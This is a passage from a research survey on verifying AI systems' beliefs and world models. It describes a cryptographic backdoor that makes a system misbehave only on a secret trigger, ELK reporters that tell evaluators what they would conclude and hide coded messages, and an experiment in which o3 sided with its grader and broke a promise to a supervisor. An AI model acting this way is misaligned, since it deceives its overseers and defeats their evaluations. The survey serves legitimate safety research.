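Srivastava proves a separate bound for testers who choose each question in the light of earlier answers. The proof scatters the critical condition over all possible questions without any pattern, so that every question has the same probability ε of meeting it, however the tester chooses. In the worst case, the expected error is then at least

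(εL/4)(1−mε)

This bound is much weaker because it contains ε where the bound for random tests has δ. A condition with no pattern is as rare in use as it is in tests, so it does little harm. With ε = 1/10,000, L = 1 and 1,000 tests, the minimum error is about 0.00002, compared with 0.11 in the earlier example. Testers who can choose their questions therefore have little to worry about from this theorem, unless something makes the condition far more common in use than in their search.

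Srivastava shows that cryptography could do this with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. A saboteur could build a system that misbehaves only when a question contains two codes, one of which is the function's output for the other. Anyone with the key could put a matching pair into every question in use, making δ equal to 1. A tester who has neither the key nor the function would have practically no chance of finding a pair, even with millions of questions. The result assumes that such functions exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption. It fails if the tester can compute the function, because the tester could then make a matching pair.

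That is a model of sabotage. If an adviser is merely ignorant about frozen ground, there is no reason to expect its ignorance to be hidden in a cryptographic pattern. Evaluation awareness is a more realistic worry because it requires no cryptography.

Skilled searching can also be far more efficient than random testing. Kaur measures a search by how much more often it finds failures in bad systems than in acceptable ones. Suppose a search reports a failure for 90% of bad systems and 10% of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to find nothing if the system is acceptable as if it is bad. Random testing would need about 4,400 questions without a failure to provide as much evidence, if bad systems failed on 1 question in 1,000 and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. But a search that often provokes failures isn't necessarily informative. If this one reported failures for 85% of acceptable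 systems instead of 10%, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to find nothing in an acceptable system as in a bad one.

These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. To measure how often a search catches bad systems, testers must try it on a system known to have the fault, such as a model organism. The measured rate will be too high if the system they care about hides its fault better than the known one does. Kaur also warns that a search in which each question builds on the last counts as one trial, even if it has a hundred questions.

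Srivastava's paper also covers testers who can look inside the system, and suggests that this access overcomes the problem of rare conditions. Suppose a probe can tell whether the critical condition is active, and is right 90% of the time both when it is and when it isn't. By Srivastava's formula, about 15,400 samples of real use and as many test questions are then enough to estimate the average loss to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. However, the black-box testers in the other theorems get no samples of real use. By a standard statistical bound, about 185 such samples would be enough without a probe if the testers could recognise errors. Much of the advantage therefore comes from seeing how people use the system, which doesn't require access to its internals.

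### Reading a model from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach a more encouraging result about outside testing. They consider an agent in a world with a limited number of states. Taking a given action in a given state leads to a given outcome with some probability P, and a complete list of these probabilities is a world model. The tester cannot see inside the agent but can give it goals and watch what it does.

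Suppose an AI system controls a sluice gate above the town. A tester wants to know how likely the system takes it to be that opening the gate when the river is high will keep Mill Street dry. The true probability is 0.3. The procedure works like this:

1. The tester gives the system a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Both involve opening the gate on ten occasions when the river is high. The system succeeds either if the street stays dry at most k times or if it stays dry more than k times, depending on which option it picks.
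2. Each option requires a different first action, such as sounding the siren or closing the footbridge. The system has to commit itself at the start, and its first action reveals its choice.
3. The tester repeats this with higher and higher values of k. "More than k" is the better bet at first, but "at most k" eventually overtakes it, and a capable system switches at that point.
4. The switch comes at the median number of successes, which is close to P times the number of attempts. The tester subtracts a half from the value of k at the switch and divides by the number of attempts to estimate P.

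| k | Chance of at most k dry streets in ten | Chance of more than k | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than k |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most k |

Here a capable system switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 2.5/10 = 0.25. With 100 attempts it would switch at k = 30, which gives 29.5/100 = 0.295. The tester needs to see only the first action each time, so they don't have to wait for the river to rise, and the system never has to state a probability. The tester can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent that can choose well between such options must have learned an accurate model, whatever its design or training.

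Since real agents make mistakes, the theorem allows a failure rate, which the paper also calls δ. It has nothing to do with Srivastava's δ. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves every goal with at least 90% of the best possible probability. Such an agent may choose wrongly when the two options are almost equally likely, which blurs the switching point. The other quantity that matters is the depth n of the goals the agent can handle, meaning the number of sub-goals in sequence. Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of 101. The error in the estimate is at most

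√(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ)))

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error limit is 0.075 when P is 0.5, which is small enough for many purposes. When P is 0.001, the limit is 0.0047, nearly five times P.

This is because an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and one with a probability of 1 in 100 will both probably not happen in 50 attempts. "At most zero times" is the better bet in both cases, so even a perfect agent makes the same choices. On these goals, its behaviour is the same for every probability below about 1.4%. To guarantee an error of no more than half of P when P is 0.001, the agent would need to handle goals about 8,900 steps deep. The required depth grows roughly in proportion to 1/P, as does the number of tests needed in random testing. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one that plans over a limited horizon, need not learn about some rare events at all.

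They also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the recovered models had an average error of 0.066 when the tester used goals of depth 10, and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on only 500 steps, the error stayed above 0.15 at every depth. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's requirement, but the procedure still recovered reasonable models from the better-trained ones. These errors are averages and could hide large errors about particular events.

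### When the theorem applies

The proof assumes that the world's probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Neither assumption holds in the valley. The river behaved differently after the landowner drained the marsh, and the town can't return to its earlier state after a flood that destroys houses or kills people. The procedure depends on both assumptions because it uses goals that return to the same situation again and again.

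The theorem also applies only to agents that pursue goals over several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead cannot be used to put bounds on any of the probabilities, even if the agent always chooses perfectly. Such an agent has to know which action is best but not how good it is. If one gate keeps the street dry 90% of the time and another 80%, it chooses the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 9% and 8%. The main theorem therefore does not cover a flood adviser that only answers separate questions and never has to carry out a plan.

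Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the world's probabilities, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

Two other assumptions are that the agent never chooses at random and that it can see the full state of the world. Language models often choose partly at random, and nobody can see the full state of a river. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, at a price. For an agent that chooses at random, the tester looks for the point at which one first action becomes more probable than the other. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options achieves at least half the best possible probability and reveals nothing. With N attempts, the error is at most

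√(2P(1−P)K/N) + 2K/(3N) + 1/N, where K = ln(2(1−δ)/(1−2δ))

For 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, this comes to 0.12 when P is 0.5, instead of 0.075. When P is 0.001, it is about 0.037, so the error in estimating a rare event's probability could be more than 36 times the probability itself. A tester would also have to repeat each question many times to learn how often the agent chooses each action.

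The extension to partial observation holds even if the agent sees nothing, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. It holds because the goals refer to the true state of the world and have no deadline. A blind agent can act at random until it happens to be in the right state and take the right action, perhaps without ever knowing that it has succeeded. It only has to get the first choice between the two options right, which requires the true probability. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, an ideal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might be false if agents also had to achieve their goals quickly. The sluice gate's controller would have to, so the extension offers the town less reassurance than it first seems to.

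Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The tester can offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, such as two dry streets in a row or five wet ones. The number of goals in this proof grows only in proportion to their depth. This makes the theorem easier to apply, since an agent has to be competent at far fewer goals.

### Knowing that an agent is competent

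The two main results are compatible. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent has an accurate model if it is competent at all the relevant goals, and Srivastava proves that random tests may not reveal whether it is that competent. Srivastava's faulty system does well in nearly every test but badly under one condition. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives no guarantee about such a system, because it may fail at goals that involve that condition.

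Testers can still use the theorem in reverse. An agent whose choices imply a badly wrong probability for a common event must fail at some goal on a known list, so testers can work through the list instead of waiting for the fault to appear by chance. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are only 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome to check. But a description of the valley using 20 measurements with ten possible values each would have 10²⁰ states, and testers would have to decide which ones mattered.

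They would also need a way to score the results, which is hard because Richens and colleagues define competence by comparison with the best that any agent could do. Suppose the sluice controller keeps Mill Street dry in 60% of storms. If the best possible controller would manage 62%, its failure rate is about 0.03, which is excellent. If the best would manage 95%, its failure rate is 0.37. The council can't calculate the failure rate from its own records because it doesn't know how well the best possible controller would do. It can sometimes show that a system is not competent, because a rival that manages 80% under the same conditions proves that the failure rate is at least 0.25. Failing to find a better rival is much weaker evidence that the system is competent.

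Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent bases its choices only on its goal and the current state, it will fall below any fixed standard of competence on some sufficiently deep goal. Small errors can build up. An agent that achieved 99% of the best possible success at each step would achieve about 37% over 100 steps and less than 1% over 500. Testers therefore can't count on getting ever more accurate models from a real agent just by giving it deeper goals.

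Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's model one piece at a time. Their procedure uses goals whose best possible success depends on a single probability, and checks whether the agent's choices fit the true value. If the agent passes, the procedure guarantees a more accurate estimate than the original theorem. In one comparison at a depth of 100, its upper limit on the error was 0.67 percentage points, against 5.31 for the earlier bound. However, the procedure needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input. To certify what the sluice controller has learned about rain on frozen ground, the council would already have to know how the river responds to it, so it would learn nothing new about the river. Certification is still useful for an agent whose model is implicit, because it shows where the agent's plans rely on accurate probabilities.

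Watching the agent's behaviour without such a reference point can be misleading. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, there is always another possible world in which the same behaviour would be competent. Suppose the sluice controller always opens the gate too late. That timing would be sensible on a river that rose more slowly, so a tester who assumed the controller was competent would wrongly conclude that the river rises slowly.

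Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the tester assumes only that the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own model, not that the agent is competent in the real world. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. The tester would again find "the river rises slowly", but would now treat it as the controller's belief, which an engineer could compare with the gauge at the bridge. This is probably the most promising use of the theorem for verification, because it separates finding out what a system believes from checking whether the belief is true. It works only if the system's choices follow its beliefs, so it would fail on a system that chose whatever its testers seemed to want.

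These results let people establish that an agent is competent only if they have some way of checking outcomes, but the checking can be simpler than the task. Councillors who could never assess a model of the river can see whether a street is dry, and for ordinary storms a few winters may give them enough cases. For a flood with a 1% chance each year, they would have to wait about 300 years for a 95% chance of seeing one. They could look at 300 valleys for one year instead, but one storm can flood many valleys at once, and they would need some reason to think the other valleys resembled their own.

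## The argument that truthful answers and pleasing answers can look the same

The easiest way to find out what an AI system believes would be to ask it. Developers can train a system to answer correctly when people know the answers, and hope that it will also answer honestly when they don't. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue that this may fail because a system that reports what it believes can get the same training score as one that reports what people would conclude. They call the system's knowledge "latent" because it guides the system's predictions without appearing in its output.

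### The diamond and the camera

In their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks and traps, which are too complicated for people to follow. The system's core is a predictor that uses the footage so far from a camera in the room, together with a possible sequence of actions, to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly.

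A video can look good even when the diamond is gone. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a thief who tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. A plan that lets this happen gets as good a rating as a plan that stops the thief. Similarly, a system that controls the town's sluice gates and aims for low readings at the bridge might send water around the gauge and into Mill Street. More cameras or gauges would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than a capable system can find ways around them.

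The predictor must somehow represent the photo, or it couldn't correctly predict what the camera would show with the photo in place. In the thin sense of "belief" used here, it believes that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on simple break-ins, where people can tell what happened.

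### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce either of two very different reporters. Here, z is the predictor's internal state, and v is everything a human observer would see, which is the video and the list of actions.

- The direct translator computes T(z). It finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words.
- The human simulator computes H(v). It works out what a person who saw v would conclude.

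| What happens | Direct translator: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond in the room?" |
|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the thief | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| The thief covers the lens with a photo, then takes the diamond | No | Yes |

People label the training data by looking at v, so the labels are H(v) and the human simulator matches all of them. The direct translator matches them only where people are right. If people label 1,000 break-ins without a mistake, both reporters score 1,000. If a trick fools people ten times, the direct translator scores 990, because its correct answers don't match the ten wrong labels, while the human simulator still scores 1,000. Labelling mistakes therefore favour the human simulator. The two reporters give different answers only when people would be wrong, which is when people most need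 a reporter's help.

Asking more questions doesn't solve this, because the testers would mark the human simulator's wrong answer as correct. In Srivastava's example, by contrast, random testing would eventually reveal the fault in the system.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of the argument. They call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable, given what it has observed. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible on the training objective simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided that the training method does not favor some equally capable systems over others. This second theorem shows that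 training cannot guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how likely dishonesty is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. The problem would be harder if the system had nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

### Proposals from a contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training methods that would produce the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, including 32 full prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win without solving the problem if it handled every counterexample ARC had already described. ARC then gave a new counterexample to each of the main winning ideas.

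One family of proposals would reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. Suppose the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in another, but a photo hides the theft, so the two videos are identical. The human simulator gives the same answer both times, while the direct translator gives different answers.

The counterexample is a reporter that randomizes. Suppose a person who watched the video would think there was a 5% chance that someone had stolen the diamond. The reporter could use some irrelevant detail of the predictor's state as a random number, and answer "stolen" in 5% of such cases. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state but not with whether a theft took place. It would still do well in training, because people are almost certain about the cases they label, which leaves little to randomize. ARC gave the best of these proposals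 only honourable mentions, because its original report already covered the underlying weakness.

Developers could try to fix this by rewarding answers that are useful as well as varied. They could train another AI to use the reporter's answers for a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter when this AI succeeds. Random answers would be hard to use, but the reporter could hide a code in its wording. For example, "it is still there" could mean one thing to the other AI and "the diamond has not moved" another. Developers could prevent this by allowing only "yes" and "no" and checking that the answers are consistent. The reporter might then hide its code in answers that nobody can check, such as those about what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could rule out irrelevant questions, but if tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant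 facts unsettled. This counterexample requires the reporter to hide a code this way efficiently. ARC considered that a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

Another winning idea was to require continuity. For example, a thief might put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and nobody watching could notice. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so the direct translator describes them in almost the same way, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could penalise such jumps. However, this works only if similar events have similar representations inside the predictor. If the predictor stored its picture of the world as sentences, adding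 the word "not" would barely alter its state but completely change what the state meant, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

### Which reporter training would produce

These counterexamples describe ways a system could turn out, and ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that such situations may or may not come up in practice. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one possible case in which it fails, a far stricter standard than engineers normally use. They defend this standard by arguing that a method that works while people can still outwit AI systems may fail, with little warning, soon after people no longer can. Christiano estimated the chance that some method could meet the standard at about 50%.

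The objection is stronger against ARC's standard for training methods than against the argument about evidence. A developer may reasonably choose a method that will probably work. But either reporter is equally likely to answer every checkable question correctly, so Goldman's likelihood ratio is 1. If the council thought there was an 80% chance its adviser was a direct translator, the estimate should still be 80% after the adviser answers 1,000 checkable questions correctly. Any further confidence has to come from knowing something about what training tends to produce.

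There is some reason to expect training to produce the direct translator, because it only has to look up where the predictor thinks the diamond is, whereas the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Christiano and colleagues argue, however, that the human simulator only has to be as complicated as human reasoning, while translation becomes more complicated as the predictor grows. If the predictor tracked every atom, which they admit is unrealistic, finding the diamond among them might be harder than imitating a person. A more realistic concern is that language models probably already represent what people would conclude, because they learn from human writing. A reporter built on one could therefore simulate people without having to learn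 much more.

Researchers have tested a related question by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong model often becomes more accurate than its teacher, so it isn't just copying the teacher's answers. But *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that these models still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confident mistakes in the labels can be very damaging when conditions change. Harris and colleagues suggest that strong models may ignore a teacher's scattered errors, which would be complicated to learn, but pick up systematic ones. A model could learn to agree with the user in this way, because that simple rule can explain a lot of feedback. The camera trick would also produce systematic errors, because it fools people in the same way every time.

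Developers can also try to do without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that reached 80% accuracy on a task where models are much better than people. It matched training on correct labels, while human annotators reached about 60%. The method failed when the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model connected mentioning the sun with quality. Whether a diamond is really in a room is probably a more familiar concept to a model, but so is whether people would think it is there. The researchers also needed the correct answers to know that their method had worked.

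Harris and colleagues propose keeping imperfect feedback but telling the model how imperfect it is. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answers to one-digit additions were right, and training partly rewarded it for agreeing with the user. Each example included a label for how easily the evaluator was swayed. The researchers then asked the model to answer for an evaluator who could not be swayed, a case that was not in its training. It accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, although three of the nine training runs did not show this improvement.

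ARC had considered a similar idea during the contest, which was to train a model on labels from increasingly careful judges and extrapolate to a perfect one. ARC worried that the model would learn how each judge produced labels and then behave badly when asked about a judge who could not exist. The addition experiment hardly tests this worry, because it is easy to find evaluators who can add and don't give in to users, but nobody can supply one who sees through every possible camera trick.

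### Doing the science or reading the internals

Some critics think eliciting latent knowledge is really one of two other problems. The first is the scientific problem of finding out the truth about the vault, which requires investigating it. The second is finding out what the predictor believes, whether or not it is true, which requires learning to read its internals. These critics consider rewarding a reporter for its answers a poor substitute for either approach.

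Christiano and colleagues considered using AI assistants to speed up science until people understood everything the predictor had learned. They object that training may discover useful patterns with far fewer resources than any process people can follow. By the time people understood one way of fooling the camera, the system might have learned others. Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone.

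ARC largely agrees with the critics about reading internals. It suspects that better data alone cannot solve the problem and that developers must "open up the black box", using a reporter's structure as well as its answers. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares one such proposal to testing a Chinese translator by playing a recording in Klingon. A translator who still produces fluent English is faking. Similarly, a human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it should keep working if developers replace the predictor with one that represents the world differently. Developers could penalise reporters that work too easily with the replacement. However, a human simulator would escape the penalty if it detected the change of predictor and gave nonsensical answers.

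Reading a network's internals has a similar problem. People have to check an interpretation against facts they already know, and a large network contains so many numbers that several interpretations may fit those facts. Those interpretations may still differ about the photo on the lens, as the two reporters do.

In experiments on hidden knowledge so far, methods that don't inspect a model's internals have worked better than this debate might suggest. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to discover the secret. The most effective techniques were black-box ones, in which the auditor supplies the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.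 Techniques based on the model's internals also helped, but less.

Another study, *eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with nlas* (2026), used tools that put a model's internal activity into words. It applied them to monitors, which are models that check whether other models are exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. On some datasets the tools revealed more of what the monitors had detected than direct questions did, but the monitors' written reasoning revealed even more. In both studies the researchers could recognise success because they knew what there was to find, but people questioning the vault's reporter would not know this.

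### A model that followed its grader

Christiano and colleagues did not test their argument experimentally. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since tested a closely related idea, that training teaches a model to do what its grader rewards even when its users or developers want something else. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers.

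The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, which implied that the grader preferred a certain feature of computer code and that users preferred its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The features were harmless, such as single or double quotation marks. The measure was

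grader gap = R(grader wants f, users want not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, users want f)

where R is how often the model's code had feature f. In other versions, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law took the place of users. Setting the grader against another party matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. The researchers used documents instead of simply stating the preferences in a prompt because a model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

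They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty by making a model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents implied either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

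| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Testers who made it obvious that they were grading honesty would therefore have preferred the late version, even though its honesty depended more on being graded.

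The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests its results showed a model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. It also gave the expected result for a Redwood Research model whose training had led it to cheat on coding tasks. On one set of short tasks, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points for that model and 33 for the original.

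This makes it more plausible that training can produce a system that tracks its evaluator instead of what the evaluator is supposed to measure, which is one step in Christiano and colleagues' argument. But Højmark and colleagues studied what models did, not whether they accurately reported facts that people couldn't check. A human simulator also need not represent the fact that it is being graded. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The results don't show how often training produces human simulators.

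The experiment also gives some grounds for optimism, because it distinguished two tendencies that ordinary tests cannot. A similar test might work on the flood adviser. Its developer could train two copies to believe that a landowner had drained the marsh, and train one to believe that the council knew this and the other that it did not. If the second copy gave a lower estimate of the flood risk than the first, it would probably be reporting what the council would conclude. The council could not run this test itself, because the test requires retraining the adviser. Højmark and colleagues are also unsure whether their method will keep working on models capable enough to notice that someone has implanted a belief.

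## Experiments in worlds whose rules are known

Nobody has a complete list of the river's true rules, so nobody can check the flood adviser's model of the river against them. Researchers can instead choose a world whose rules they know, such as a street map or a board game. They train a model only on sequences from that world, then check its behaviour against the rules. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, uses chess because a program can work out the exact position in any game from the moves so far.

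The obvious check, whether each next step the model proposes is legal, may reveal little about the accuracy of its world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an imagined version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping disks until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because a column is hardly ever full.

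### Two tests of structure

Vafa and colleagues propose two better tests, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a sluice gate has four positions, from 0 (closed) to 3 (fully open). It starts closed, and each command raises or lowers it by one position. A model learns only from long lists of valid commands.

- **Same state, same continuations.** "Raise" and "raise, raise, lower" both leave the gate at position 1. Whatever the model allows after one history, it should allow after the other.
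- **Different states, different continuations.** "Raise" leaves the gate at position 1, and "raise, raise" leaves it at position 2. Either command is valid next in both cases, so checking single steps cannot tell the positions apart. Checking two steps can, because "raise, raise" is possible from position 1 but not from position 2.

Neither test requires access to the model's internals. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the model gives each step a probability above 1%.

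The researchers applied the tests to models trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on real taxi journeys. The models were given the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, but never a map. One model was trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

| Training routes | Next turn is valid | Same state: histories treated alike | Different states: distinguishing continuations found |
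|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | almost 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | almost 100% | 50% | 100% |

The models were excellent by ordinary standards. For journeys that were not in its training data, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. A probe could also read the current intersection from that model's activations about 91% of the time.

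The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the third model's routes. Their method used real streets wherever it could, but the map still contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors alone would not explain these flaws, because when the researchers added such errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

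The faults mattered when the model had to leave its chosen route. When the researchers replaced 1% of the first model's turns with other valid turns, as a road closure might, the share of journeys it completed validly fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The model trained on random routes still completed nearly every journey at 10%, and 74% of them when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns. So a model with a badly wrong map can still cope with detours, but a user could not have learned from the first model's performance on ordinary journeys that detours would make it fail.

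### Provoking illegal moves

A model's mistakes may be rare on ordinary sequences and common on others, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, go looking for them. They call a model sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s that has a legal continuation

Here, s is the list of moves so far, m(s) is the model's next move, and W(s) is the set of legal moves. A sound model never breaks the rules, although it may not represent every legal move. One illegal move proves that a model is unsound. The definition also avoids the 1% threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity consider arbitrary.

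The researchers trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods. Some collections contained random legal moves, and others contained games played by people or chess engines. Two of the methods were next-token prediction and learning the whole set of legal moves at once. The other two combined each of these with a second task, reporting the board position. On ordinary games, the models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

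Each model then played 1,000 games against each of several opponents, starting from openings in its training data. The opponents played only legal moves and tried to lead the model into an illegal one. These are the results for the model trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games:

| How the opponent chose among its legal moves | Games in which the model made an illegal move |
|---|---|
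| The move the model considered most likely | 17% |
| The move the model considered least likely | 52% |
| The move that made a probe's reading of the board most inaccurate | 54% |
| At random | 67% |
| The move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply | 97% |

In the first row, the model is in effect playing itself. Its failure rate of 17% is close to what we would expect from its ordinary error rate, since a model with an independent 0.25% chance of error on each move will make an illegal move in about 16% of games in which it plays 70 moves. The strongest opponent raised the failure rate to 97% with the same model and rules. For most of the 24 models, at least one opponent caused a failure in nearly every game, and none of the models was sound.

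The strongest opponent used only the model's output probabilities and a program that encoded the rules. It easily beat the opponent that read the model's internals, and the latter did worse than random play. This is encouraging for outside auditors, though many of them cannot see output probabilities. Internals may still be useful, because the opponent that read them relied on the false assumption that disrupting the probe's reading of the board would also disrupt the model's choice of move.

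Balogh and Jelasity looked at the illegal moves this opponent provoked from the model in the table. Only 14% of them would have been legal on the board that the probe read. In the other 86%, the model played a move that the information in its activations ruled out. They also calculated which changes to the activations would improve the reading of the board and which would improve the choice of move. In all 24 models, the two directions of change were almost unrelated. Training models to report the board made little difference to soundness.

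They conclude that in most of the models, the board state that the probe recovered had no causal effect on the predictions. The evidence is indirect, and the probes read only the last layer of each network, so earlier layers may use a representation of the board that the probes missed. Still, the result suggests that networks carry information they never use.

The next-token model trained on 16 million human games at first looked much sounder than some others. It made an illegal move in only 11% of games against random play and in fewer than 40% against the strongest opponent. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its moves were bringing games back towards familiar positions. When they began each game with 60 random legal moves, the figures rose to 50% and 86%. Many models also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although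 the rules for moving pieces don't change as a game gets longer.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model that makes no mistakes at its original task may still lack the structure that people hope it has learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for that structure by giving a trained model a small amount of data about a new but related task and examining how it extrapolates. If the model has learned the laws of a world, its extrapolations should be consistent with those laws.

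They trained a model on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of new orbits were almost perfect. Then they trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force depend on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The researchers searched for the formula that best described the model's answers in each of five samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor that had the true masses and positions, so the search was not at fault.

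A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests why this happens. Researchers took a model trained to predict legal moves and trained it to draw the board. It often drew a board that was wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Next-move training had rewarded it only for representing enough of the board to predict legal moves. Similarly, a model of the sluice gate could fail to distinguish positions 1 and 2 and still get every next command right.

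Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that design choices explain much of the failure with planets. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from data which symbols represented neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the model was given.

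With 100 past positions, the model's activations encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less accurately. With only two, the reverse was true. Liu and colleagues compare the first model to Kepler, who described the shape of orbits, and the second to Newton, who explained them. The Keplerian model predicted more accurately, so anyone choosing between the two on that basis would have picked the one that encoded the force less accurately.

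This complicates the conclusion drawn from the 2025 experiment. An ellipse correctly describes an undisturbed orbit, so a model that fails a test for Newton's law may have learned some other structure that is also real. That structure may remain accurate under some changes but not others. A model that continues ellipses should fail if a passing star pulls the planet off course, and a flood adviser that continues the usual shape of past floods should fail once the marsh is gone. Liu and colleagues speculate that models based on forces would predict better after such changes.

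### Video worlds and written-out models

Researchers have recently applied the same approach to systems that generate video of a world in response to a user's actions. The video can be convincing enough to hide mistakes, so the tests focus on facts that it doesn't show.

In *State World Models*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) built 50 pairs of scenes with the same first image and action but a different hidden fact. For example, a chest should open if the player has a key and stay locked otherwise. The video model receives the hidden fact and the relevant rule as text. This is close to testing whether different states have different continuations, as they should.

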